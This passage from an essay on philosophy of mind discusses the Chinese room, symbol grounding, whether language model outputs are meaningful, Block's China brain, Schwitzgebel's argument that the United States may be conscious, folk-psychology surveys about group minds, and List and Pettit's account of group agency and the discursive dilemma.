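In 1991 Fodor changed his position, now holding that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with no person in between. On this definition Searle's room does not run the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs, so the room is irrelevant to what that program could do. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms he had received. He thought Fodor was claiming, without argument, that the man fails to carry out the program's steps because he sets out to carry them out.

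Searle has the stronger argument in that exchange. Fodor's later standard has the same problem as Pat Hayes's view that human clerks could never make up a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient whose surgeons replace one failing nerve cell with an artificial one, which Searle operates by radio according to a program. The rest of the patient's nervous system behaves as before. It is hard to believe that the patient's brain has stopped running whatever program it ran just because a man is now part of the causal chain. Fodor's 1980 position is safer, because its main point holds whether or not the man is an unsuitable link.

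### Meaning outside the head

Around the time of Searle's paper, many philosophers were coming to think that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined a brain in a vat whose nerves are connected to a computer that supplies a virtual world. The brain might produce sentences that sound like English, but its word "vat" does not refer to vats, because the brain has never seen or handled one. It therefore can't wonder whether it is a brain in a vat.

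On this view, called externalism, what something is about doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it. A photograph of Turing is a photograph of Turing because of how it was made, even if everyone who sees it thinks it shows someone else. Similarly, a robot's sentence "I am now in the clock-room" could be about that robot because the robot's location caused it to produce the sentence. Searle resisted externalism and continued to think of meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness.

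On a rival account, a state gets its meaning from its connections to the system's other states. A state might represent kiwis because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless", which are linked to further states. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, shows why these connections are not enough. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown characters, so the learner stays on what Harnad called a merry-go-round and never finds out what any of them mean.

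*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) argues that a learner who has grasped some words in another way can learn the rest from definitions. Someone who already knows what bread, meat and frying are can learn what a hamburger is without seeing one. A system may therefore need only a limited number of symbols with direct connections to the world.

Harnad proposed grounding symbols in sensory representations, such as an image of a horse's shape and a record of the features that distinguish horses from other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this only connects one kind of representation to another. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The model would connect the word "dog" with the sight and sound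 of dogs in great detail, but it would still have only recordings, and we would still need to explain what makes those recordings about dogs.

They conclude that the relevant kind of grounding is the one that connects a representation to the thing itself, which they call referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees on this point but thinks that the problem remains unsolved for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution, which draws on existing theories of mental representation, has two conditions:

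1. The state carries information about something in the world, because that thing causes it, perhaps through a long chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training has kept the state because it carries that information.

The first condition alone would be too weak, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it. It also doesn't allow for error, because smoke can't be wrong. The second condition supplies a standard for what counts as an error. Certain cells in the visual part of the brain fire when an edge is in view, and evolution kept them because they do. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform the function it was selected for, and so it misrepresents the scene.

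### Meaning of its own and meaning on loan

Philosophers distinguish original intentionality, which a mind has in itself, from derived intentionality, which exists only for an observer. Searle holds that written words and computer states have only derived intentionality. Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction. He thinks all intentionality is derived, even that of human beings, because describing someone as having beliefs is a way of predicting what they will do.

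If the distinction holds, a system's parts might have only derived meaning while the whole has original meaning. Whether this is possible depends on where the parts get their meaning. The red numbers in New York stood for negative numbers only because the planners had decided they would. The cell that detects edges also depends on something beyond itself, since its firing in a dish would carry no information about edges. But it depends on the rest of the animal, which uses the signal to get around, and not on an outside interpreter. A component's symbols can therefore get all their meaning from their role in the whole rather than from users. In that case, it would be misleading to say that the whole has only the meaning people give it.

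The philosopher Fred Dretske was stricter about which systems qualify. He agreed with Searle that people add with adding machines, which don't add themselves. He held that a state needs the right history to have real content, and compared most machine states to counterfeit money, which can look perfect but has the wrong origin. By the right history he meant natural selection or learning, so his view seems to allow real content in a machine that learns.

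### Are language models' outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a conclusion close to Searle's by different reasoning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, that language models lack these intentions, and that the models' outputs therefore mean nothing.

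To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can all see what it is and naturally assume she means the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners understood it differently.

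Sita has the intention if she has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and one of them led her to speak, even if she wasn't conscious of it. This requires much less than a commitment to a course of action.

Their main reason for the second premise is that training teaches a model to predict pieces of text, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict text. They add that a model first converts text into numbers, and "bat" gets the same number in both senses. If someone asks how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, a New Yorker remembers that the F train goes there, while the model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Readers then supply the meaning, as they might if an ant crawling in the sand happened to trace an English sentence.

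The claim about "bat" is true only of the model's input. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that current models then represent a word according to its context, so they represent "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the two patterns for "bat" are still only numbers, and that nothing in them determines which one is about animals.

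The best reply is that language models borrow their reference from the people who wrote the text they were trained on. Mandelkern and Linzen made this argument in 2024 with an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's only belief about Peano is false, but her statement is still about Peano. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models also get their words from people who use those words to refer to things.

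Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that borrowing requires an intention too. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who noted that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. This example shows that a speaker can stop borrowing by deciding to use a name differently, but it doesn't clearly show that a speaker who goes on using the name as others do needs a further intention.

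Borrowing from the language community can't fully explain what a word refers to, since English speakers use "bat" for both the animal and the club. The community would determine what the word can refer to, but something else has to select one of these each time the word is used. In a model, the context-dependent pattern that produced the word could do that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behavior. The effects of a model's internal patterns on its output seem to fit that description if those patterns represent anything, which is still in dispute.

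Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some symbols inside language models are about the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium because the word reached them through a chain of other people. A language model can be another link in that chain, which meets their first condition, a causal connection to the world. They argue that later training can meet the second, that internal states are selected for tracking the world. In this training, people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, which preserves internal states that help the model get facts right.

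This second step is less secure than the first. The people who rank the answers can reward only what they believe to be true. If they share a mistake, training will favor it, so the states that training keeps might track human opinion rather than the facts. The argument is stronger when the model's success doesn't depend on opinion, as when it is judged by whether a computer program it wrote runs.

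Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same internal numbers and give the same outputs as one trained on English, which they take to show that models are not sensitive to meaning. An externalist would expect this result, because two systems can be identical inside and still refer to different things if their symbols are causally connected to different things. The identical outputs therefore don't rule out that each model refers to something.

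### Tracing a symbol

A judge can test whether a system's symbols have more than lent meaning by following one of them from the event that caused it to the action it guides. The path has to cover every component, since no single one may show what the symbol is about. Suppose that Searle's robot works as a cook, with the operator inside:

| Component | What it does | What it has access to |
|---|---|---|
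| Camera | Turns the view of a smoking hamburger into digits | Light |
| Vision program | Turns the digits into a Chinese symbol | Digits |
| Operator | Looks up the symbol and hands out another | Two shapes and a rule |
| Arm | Takes the pan off the heat | A motor signal |
| Meat thermometer | Reports that the meat is done, or still cold inside | Temperature |

One day the camera picks up steam, the vision program produces the same symbol, and the arm removes the pan too early. The thermometer shows that the meat is cold, and the system adjusts the vision program so that steam no longer triggers the symbol. No component in the table knows about burnt hamburgers, but the system corrects its use of the symbol according to the state of the hamburgers. If everyone outside forgot their Chinese, the robot would go on using the symbol in the same way and correcting the same mistakes. This is good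 evidence that the symbol's connection with burning does not depend on an interpreter.

The corrections also help to show what the symbol is about. If the system changed only when the symbol failed to match a pattern in the camera's digits, the symbol might be about only that pattern. In a 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that attaching a language model to a robot body to translate spoken commands into movements does not give the model's words any new reference. They see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which is trained on images, language and movements together and so keeps some internal states because they help the robot act successfully. They leave open whether the content in a system with several models and tools belongs to one model, to a planning component or to the whole loop. In the robot cook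 it seems to belong to the loop, because the operator's symbol would lose its connection with burning if someone moved him and his rule book to a different machine.

People may also be part of what connects a symbol to the world, as they are when a language model learns about uranium from books. That does not make the symbol's meaning merely borrowed from people, or most human knowledge of uranium would be borrowed too. Anyone judging whether the meaning is borrowed should check whether people only pass on information and report errors, or whether the symbol has no connection with the world until someone reads it.

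A symbol can pass this check in a very simple system. A thermostat's switch responds to the temperature and controls the heating, and if the thermostat also adjusts itself after overheating the room, its states arguably represent temperature. Searle's objection to crediting thermostats with beliefs doesn't apply here, because a system can have states with content, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, without understanding anything or having a mind. Harnad argued in 2012 that even a robot whose symbols were properly connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding.

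## Whether the whole would have to be conscious

Someone could accept that Harnad's robot understands hamburgers in the functional sense and that its symbols are about hamburgers, but still doubt that it experiences anything. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took roughly this position on an enormous version of Searle's room, in which a hundred trillion people simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as certain that such a system "knows Chinese", but he said only that nobody can rule out its being conscious, because nobody can know what another entity experiences.

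Everyday talk also separates understanding from consciousness to some extent. People credit toddlers and dogs with understanding some words, without clearly claiming anything about their experiences. Experience may also accompany a correct answer without producing it. Daniel Tammet, who can give thousands of digits of pi, reports seeing colors that reveal the next digit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that unconscious calculation probably produces both the digit and the color.

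Searle's later view ties understanding to consciousness. It implies that a philosophical zombie, a creature that behaves exactly like a human but has no experience, would understand nothing it said. One difficulty for this view, according to the encyclopedia, is that natural selection could not have favored real understanding, because no predator, mate or fellow tribe member could tell a zombie from someone who really understood. Searle might answer that in the animals that actually evolved, the brain processes that cause experience also do the useful work, so selection favored both. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that a different kind of system doing the same work would have experiences. Anyone who credits a system with functional understanding therefore still has to decide whether it has experiences.

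### Offices, telephones and a nation

Critics of functionalism invented the best-known cases. In a 1974 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the philosopher Lawrence Davis imagined a system that meets every condition in a functionalist theory of pain, whatever its details, but has telephone lines and offices full of people where a human body has nerves. It might be a giant robot with an army of staff inside. If the theory is true, the robot is in real pain when the staff do their jobs in the right way, even if they are all calm and businesslike.

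*The China Brain* (Block, 1978) begins with a body that looks human from the outside. Inside its head, lights show what the sense organs detect, buttons work the muscles, and a card on a bulletin board shows a letter for the current state. A group of little men runs the body, each following one rule. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the rules form a machine table, which lists what the system does for every combination of state and input. According to the version of functionalism that defines mental states by such tables, the men are functionally equivalent to a person if the same table describes that person.

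Block then replaces the little men with the billion inhabitants of China. Each has a two-way radio, satellites display the letter for the current state, and more radio links connect the population to the artificial body. For an hour the nation does what the person's brain would do. Functionalism implies that the nation also has the person's mental states. Block doubts that it has any, especially qualia, so the body might scream without anything feeling pain.

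Later versions often give each citizen the job of a single nerve cell. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, citizens whose phones ring call everyone on their own lists. They need not speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. Simulating a whole brain this way would take about 100 billion people. Block's own version would take far more than he supposed. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland put the number at 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> or more. A complete table needs a rule for each combination of inputs and states, and a hundred million on-off switches can form roughly that many combinations. No nation could carry out such a table, and nobody can picture such a crowd well enough for an intuition about it to be worth much. The version with one citizen per nerve cell avoids this problem.

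Block knew that he was relying on an intuition. He admitted that no physical mechanism seems likely to have experiences, "least of all a brain", and asked whether gray tissue is any better than a group of little men. He answered that people know brains can produce experiences because they have brains and experiences themselves, but they have no such knowledge about the nation. He added that the body's screams are no evidence of pain, because its designers made it imitate a person. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the screams alone. But functionalists rely on the internal states that lead from an injury to a scream, and the nation has those states too, regardless of who arranged them.

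Block's argument depends on a rule about the burden of proof. He rejects a doctrine with an absurd consequence if there is no independent reason to believe the consequence, no good reason to believe the doctrine, and no way to explain the absurdity away. He concedes that his argument would be in trouble if someone explained the absurdity away.

### Water pipes

The brain simulator reply to Searle used a similar idea. Its supporters, at Berkeley and MIT, proposed a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story, instead of using scripts about restaurants. They argued that if that machine didn't understand the story, the Chinese speaker couldn't either.

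Searle found this an odd suggestion from supporters of strong AI, who were supposed to think that one can explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaced the program with a huge set of water pipes. The operator receives Chinese symbols and looks up in an English rule book which valves to open and close. Each pipe connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, in the Chinese speaker's brain. Once the right valves are open, the Chinese answer comes out of the pipes. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand.

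As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Searle's argument has changed here. In the original room, the evidence was that the operator learned no Chinese. The man at the valves only keeps the system going, so his ignorance is irrelevant, and the conclusion depends on the intuition that waterworks don't understand anything. Leibniz's mill argument relies on the same kind of intuition, and it applies equally to brains. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see cells squirting chemicals at one another, but no sign of understanding or experience.

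Searle has two further replies. The first is that the man could do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. Like the memorized rule book, this reply relies on the disputed premise that if a person doesn't understand, no part of him does. The second is that the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the brain's activity and not its power to cause mental states. Searle may be right, but the pipe example doesn't show that he is, because someone who thinks this power comes from the pattern will expect the pipes to have it too.

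People's judgments about these cases may also depend on how the cases are described. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged*, proposes that understanding something as a mechanism makes people less able to see it as having a mind. Searle's example describes little besides the mechanism. People might respond differently if a description of the same system began with its opinions of a novel it was reading.

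### Replacing a brain piece by piece

In David Cole's example of conscious neurons, the neurons might think only in Chinese while the person they make up knows only English. The example gives a reason to doubt the intuitions a system's parts have about the whole. It is less effective against Block, who looks at the nation from outside and doesn't rely on what any citizen notices. But an outsider isn't clearly in a better position, since nobody can see a headache by looking at nerve cells.

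A different reply, made by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in 1980, starts with someone who is certainly conscious. Pylyshyn imagined replacing the cells of the person's brain, a few at a time, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. The person would go on speaking as before, but on Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". It is hard to say when this would happen, or why one more chip should make the difference.

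David Chalmers turned this into an argument about experience in 1995. As Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues explain in *Debating Functionalism (Block, Chalmers) (Part One)*, a podcast episode, he challenges Block to describe the experiences of a creature halfway between a normal person and an unconscious duplicate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the person is conscious at the start and that the duplicate at the end, with the same functional organization, is not.
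2. Experience must then either vanish suddenly when one cell is replaced or fade along the way.
3. It is implausible that replacing one cell among billions could switch off a vivid experience.
4. If experience fades, someone halfway through might see a dull pink while sincerely reporting a bright red, and would be wrong about this although nothing had gone wrong with his reasoning.
5. That is also implausible, so the duplicate is probably conscious too.

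The fourth step is the most open to dispute. The person's reports can't count as evidence, because the chips guarantee that he will say "bright red" whatever he experiences. Block could therefore accept that people are sometimes this badly wrong about their own experience, though that would be a considerable drawback of his position. The argument also gives the independent reason Block asked for to think that an unfamiliar system with the right organization might be conscious. The argument applies most directly to the version of the nation in which each citizen does the work of one nerve cell.

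The philosopher Andy Clark thinks the size of the functional units matters. He agrees with Searle that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but blames this on its large, rigid units. Brains have "variable and flexible substructures", and Clark looks for functional organization at a much finer level, such as that of a neural network. Following William Lycan, he accepts that a system with large units might match a person's functional description yet feel nothing. A functionalist could then deny that Davis's robot is in pain if each office does the work of a whole region of the brain.

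Clark's point doesn't rule out pain in a nation with one citizen per nerve cell, because the nation's units are as fine-grained as the brain's. He would also need to explain why the level of nerve cells is fine-grained enough, since each cell contains many interacting molecules.

### The United States

Block thought it absurd that a nation arranged to work like a brain could be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that an ordinary nation may already be. By materialism he means the view that people are conscious because the matter they consist of has the right organization. His argument proceeds through a series of cases:

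1. Rabbits are conscious, because their brains and behavior are so much like ours.
2. Intelligent aliens with very different bodies would be conscious too. One of his species is a squid whose thinking takes place in a thousand tentacles. The tentacles can detach and swim away, and they stay in contact by light signals.
3. Another species looks like a woolly mammoth. Ten million tiny insects in its head and humps do the work of a brain. The animals enjoy Shakespeare, although no insect has any idea of him. A materialist should count them as conscious as well.
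4. Gaps between the parts therefore don't matter, and neither does the fact that the parts are animals.
5. The United States processes information, pursues goals and monitors itself at least as well as a rabbit does, so it is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the last step with an estimate. The United States has about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> people, and each eye has about 10<sup>8</sup> light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what these cells receive counts as information from other people, that makes about 10<sup>14</sup> connections between people, as many as a human brain has between its nerve cells. This estimate is generous, because it counts the same information a million times when a million people watch the same video. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity isn't enough, and that a huge computer download would not be conscious. He also points to the country's organization.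 It feeds itself, responds to attacks, watches for asteroids and counts its own population in a census.

Several philosophers sent Schwitzgebel objections. Fred Dretske argued that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of other beings, as a thermometer's depend on its users. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the country, not its outside users. This is a fair answer, since a component's signals can get their meaning from their role in the whole. Daniel Dennett thought it unhelpful to call the country conscious because it works so differently from a person. Schwitzgebel answers that we can call it conscious without assuming that its anger feels anything like ours.

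Chalmers raised, without endorsing it, the more serious objection that the country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from how they are connected. If the mammoth had two intelligent pilots in its hump who talked constantly, instead of ten million insects, it would arguably have no mind besides theirs. The United States seems closer to the mammoth with pilots, because when the CIA located Osama bin Laden, individual analysts who could think for themselves did much of the work. Schwitzgebel says that giving the mammoth's insects human intelligence would make no difference if its behavior still emerged from the whole in roughly the same way. But Chalmers's objection is that the country's behavior may not emerge that way.

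Someone who is sure that the United States is not conscious could run the argument in reverse and conclude that the mammoth isn't either, or that materialism is false. Schwitzgebel answers that physics and cosmology are bizarre too, so strangeness is poor evidence of falsehood. He claims only that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true.

### Minds inside minds

Neither Schwitzgebel's mammoth nor Block's nation could be conscious if no conscious being could consist of other conscious beings. Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, included such a rule in an early statement of the view. According to Schwitzgebel, Putnam stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can each feel pain separately. Putnam wanted to rule out a swarm of bees that feels a single pain, and he gave no other argument for the rule.

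Block objected that tiny conscious creatures might enter someone's brain and take over the jobs of its cells without the person noticing. Under Putnam's rule, the person would lose consciousness at once, while still talking normally and insisting that nothing had changed. Cole's conscious neurons raise the same problem.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, has a more elaborate rule. In this theory, consciousness arises wherever a system integrates information, which means, roughly, that the whole carries information its separate parts do not. When one such system lies inside another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. Tononi calls this the exclusion postulate and defends it on grounds of simplicity, since it avoids positing more minds than necessary.

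The exclusion postulate can also take consciousness away from the parts. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures, organized in the right way, that the electorate integrates more information than any single brain. One more mail-in ballot could be enough to reach that point, and every voter would then lose consciousness while continuing to behave normally. Real elections probably integrate far too little information for this to happen, so a supporter of the theory might accept the result. The appeal to simplicity is weaker, because Tononi already allows a light sensor to have a minimal degree of consciousness and so has no obvious reason to consider a group mind extravagant.

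The philosopher Christian List used integrated information theory to argue against conscious groups. *What it Might Be like to Be a Group Agent* argues that he ruled them out too quickly, since groups could in principle integrate enough information to be conscious. It adds that anyone who believes in group consciousness must explain how the experiences of many individuals could give rise to one larger experience.

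In reply to Schwitzgebel, François Kammerer proposed a more sophisticated rule against nested minds. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that the rule looks invented for the purpose and makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members. He also doubts that it excludes every actual group, and notes in *Reply to Kammerer* (2016) that Kammerer accepts this. So far none of these rules has strong enough support to settle a disputed case. The presence of a conscious person working inside a system is not by itself a reason to deny that the system is conscious.

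### What people say about companies

Block assumed that most people would find the idea of a conscious nation absurd. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested a related assumption by asking people to rate how natural sentences about a company called Acme sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). Sytsma and Machery report the results in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*. Five sentences about states such as beliefs and decisions had average scores between 5.2 and 6.6, while five about experiences such as pain and joy had average scores between 2.1 and 4.7. In another experiment, "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 5.3, but "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" scored 1.9.

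Knobe and Prinz concluded that people attribute beliefs and intentions to groups, but not experiences, because of what groups are made of. In a further experiment, people were fairly willing to say that a chair that a sorceress had given a mind could feel happy or sad (5.6), but unwilling to say this of Acme (1.8). People evidently did not require a human body, so Knobe and Prinz suggested that they may object to attributing experience to anything made up of other agents, which resembles Putnam's rule.

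Sytsma and Machery's simpler explanation was that a company can't smile, wince or cry. They repeated the main survey with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh and gave 22 others a list of sentences about behavior.

| Sentence about Acme | Average score |
|---|---|
| It intends to release a new product this January | 6.5 |
| It is now experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| It is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |
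| It is building a new factory | 6.7 |
| It is eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.2 |

People may reject the idea of Acme being in pain for much the same reason that they reject the idea of it having a burrito, because they can't picture a company doing what people in pain do. The magic chair may be easier to picture this way because it can complain. If so, the survey doesn't show that people object to what Acme is made of.

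In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Arico (2010) argues that the wording also misled Knobe and Prinz. Their sentence saying that Acme was upset gave a reason, the court's ruling, but their sentence saying that it was feeling upset gave none. Arico tested both kinds of sentence, with and without such context, on about 60 people. Context made the sentences about groups sound more natural but had no reliable effect on those about individuals. The word "feeling" made no reliable difference.

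Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, asked whether resistance to the idea of group minds is partly Western. They cite earlier research in which East Asian participants were more willing than Western ones to see a group as an agent. Their own surveys compared Americans with students in English-language courses at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. One sentence in the surveys said that the pop group Destiny's Child was feeling insecure after a poor performance. Both sets of participants ascribed experiences more readily to individuals than to groups, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong participants were students answering in English, so the result is weak evidence about East Asia in general, but it does cast doubt on the idea that everyone finds group experience equally absurd.

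Researchers also have trouble asking about experience in surveys. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, points out that ordinary language has no word for consciousness in the philosophers' sense, so researchers have to ask about pain, joy and so on. Even these words may mislead. When researchers described a wounded soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over, 70.2 percent of participants said that he has pain during the battle but doesn't feel it. So someone who says that a company is "in pain" may not mean that it experiences anything.

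Not everyone has a single, stable intuition for a survey to find, either. Knobe's *Conflicting Intuitions* presents evidence that when a thought experiment produces strong intuitions on both sides, the same people are often drawn to both. *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, by Arico, Fiala and colleagues, found that people readily ascribed conscious states to things with simple features such as eyes, distinctive motion or responses to others, and were slower to deny that such things are conscious. A population with radios has no eyes of its own, which might help explain why it seems mindless.

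None of these surveys tested Block's nation, which, unlike Acme, is designed to match a person's functional organization. They can still suggest where the sense of absurdity comes from. If it comes from missing eyes, the choice of words or a habit that varies between cultures, then a functionalist has begun to explain it away, as Block's own rule allows. That would weaken Block's argument without providing any evidence that the nation feels pain. Even a unanimous survey couldn't provide that evidence, which would have to come from an argument like Chalmers's or from a well-supported theory of consciousness.

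## When a group knows or intends what no member does

The students who would not say that Acme was in pain readily said that it intended to release a new product in January. They may have meant only that some people at Acme intended it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List considers a similar reading of "Microsoft intends to increase its profits", as shorthand for what its managers, board members or shareholders intend, but he argues that some groups have aims and beliefs of their own. If he is right, a group might intend something that no member intends, even if the group has no experiences.

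### Conditions for a group agent

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit set out the best-known account of group agents in a 2011 book. On this account, anything is an agent if it meets three conditions:

1. It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
2. It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
3. It can act on its surroundings on the basis of these states, so that it pursues its goals in line with its beliefs.

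List gives the example of someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. A company could meet the same conditions with its states spread over several people and records. Its stock list represents what is in the warehouse, a board resolution sets a target for deliveries, and the purchasing department orders more goods when stock is too low to meet the target.

These conditions don't include experience, and a system can meet them without having an intention. Turing's chess-playing paper machine arguably does, although nothing commits it to a plan.

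Many collections of people don't qualify as agents. List excludes the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because calling them an agent explains nothing about what they do. He also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public project. They act together and may share intentions, but he thinks only the individual people are agents.

Pettit distinguishes a group agent from a mere collection, such as the bond market, by its ability to adjust what it does to reach the same goal in different circumstances. Commentators may say that the bond market wants a government to cut its deficit. When traders sell the government's bonds, its borrowing costs rise, and it may then cut spending. But each trader is only protecting his or her own money. If the government ignored the higher costs, nothing in the market would look for another way to reduce the deficit. An association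 of bondholders with that goal could hire lobbyists or go to court.

### A vote that goes against every member

A group can also reach a judgment that all its members reject. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines the employees of a company that they own themselves. They must decide whether to give up a pay raise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious (P), the protection would work (Q) and they can bear the loss of pay (R). With three employees, the votes might be:

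| Issue | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: serious danger | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Q: effective protection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R: bearable loss | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| P and Q and R: give up the raise | No | No | No | No |

If the employees vote directly on the raise, they vote unanimously to keep it. If a chairperson instead takes a vote on each of the three issues and derives the decision from the results, each issue passes two to one, and the group gives up a raise that every member wanted to keep.

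Each employee's views are consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the majority views are combined. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed a milder version in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if he caused the harm and had a duty of care. Two of three judges may accept each point although only one accepts both. When there are only two premises, at least one member must accept the conclusion, because any two majorities of the same group share a member, but with three premises it is possible that nobody does.

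The group has to choose between following its members' views on every issue and keeping its own views consistent. Requiring unanimity would avoid the choice, but Pettit points out that the group would then be unable to decide many pressing questions. List and Pettit proved that the difficulty affects any plausible voting rule that settles each issue only by what the members think about that issue. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. The view they reject need not be the conclusion, since the employees could also keep the raise and declare, against the majority, that the danger is not serious.

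The problem can also develop over time among people who never agree on their reasons. Suppose a sports club votes in January not to borrow money and in March to build a clubhouse within the year. In June it learns that it can't afford to build one without a loan. Different majorities may have supported the two decisions, and a majority may still support each. The club can't carry out both, so it has to drop one or find another way to pay.

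### What the vote proves

The employees' vote proves that a group's judgment on a question can differ from every member's, so we cannot infer that a group lacks a view just because no member holds it. The votes on the danger, the protection and the loss of pay completely determine the group's judgment. The members' opinions on the raise itself are neither needed nor enough to determine it.

The example is weaker evidence of understanding, because the employees understand both the question and the answer. They lack only the belief that they should give up the raise. The students in Dneprov's stadium, by contrast, could not read the sentence they were translating. A printed form could also combine the employees' votes, and nobody would say that the form had a mind.

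Pettit nevertheless titled his paper "Groups with Minds of Their Own", and List and Pettit wrote that a group agent must develop a mind that does not simply reflect its members' minds. Spiegel objects in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) that they introduce this mind only to get the group out of a logical difficulty. One could just as well say that the voters have failed to form a group view, or relax the conditions on voting until they reach a result most of them accept.

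The voting results show that if a group is to have consistent views on connected issues, nobody can work out those views by counting opinions on each issue separately. Spiegel is right that the results don't show that a group mind exists. Whether a particular group has such views depends on what it does next. The group's judgment has guided what happened if the employees' pay stays the same and an electrician arrives to install the protection, but it was only a calculation if they ignore the result and take the raise.

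### Whether members must share an intention

People go for walks, paint houses and play football together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, philosophers agree that this happens but disagree about how to understand it. Searle proposed an answer in his 1990 essay *Collective Intentions and Actions*.

Ludwig introduces the topic in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* with one of Searle's examples. People are sitting on the grass in a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to the same shelter, each intending to get out of the rain. In another version, they are dancers whose choreography requires them to run to the shelter. The movements could be exactly the same, but only the dancers are doing something together.

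Searle located collective intentions in individual minds. Lepore (1998) explains in *Speech acts and intentionality* that each person in a football game has an intention of the form "we intend to play football." Searle thought this could not be reduced to intentions such as "I intend to run downfield twenty yards." But he also rejected the idea of a communal mind. He held that brains cause all mental states, so every "we intend" must be in some individual's head. Even someone who was deceived about having teammates could have such an intention. On this account, a collective intention requires an individual who has it but does not require a group.

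Spiegel, who also locates intentions in individuals, draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on human evolution. Tomasello holds that early humans had to hunt together or starve, and so developed the ability to form a joint goal and take on roles in pursuing it. Wild chimpanzees also hunt monkeys in groups, but after the catch each tries to grab the meat for itself. Tomasello therefore thinks the chimpanzees coordinate their movements without sharing a goal, like people who run to the same shelter in a storm. This is some evidence that shared intentions made human cooperation possible, but it doesn't show that every group agent needs them.

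The article *Group Agency* reports that most scholars in the field require a group agent to have a corresponding group intention, but that List and Pettit allow for a group agent without a joint intention in certain circumstances. In the usual case they describe, the members intend to form a group and make it work, but List and Pettit's three conditions don't require this.

Suppose the founder of a mail-order business divides the work among freelancers who have never met and believe they are working for different clients. One forecasts sales, another compares the forecast with a fixed target, a third orders goods, and a fourth finds new suppliers when deliveries fail. The founder dies, but the instructions and payments continue. The business still represents its stock, has a target and acts to meet it, although nobody involved thinks, "We intend to keep the warehouse full."

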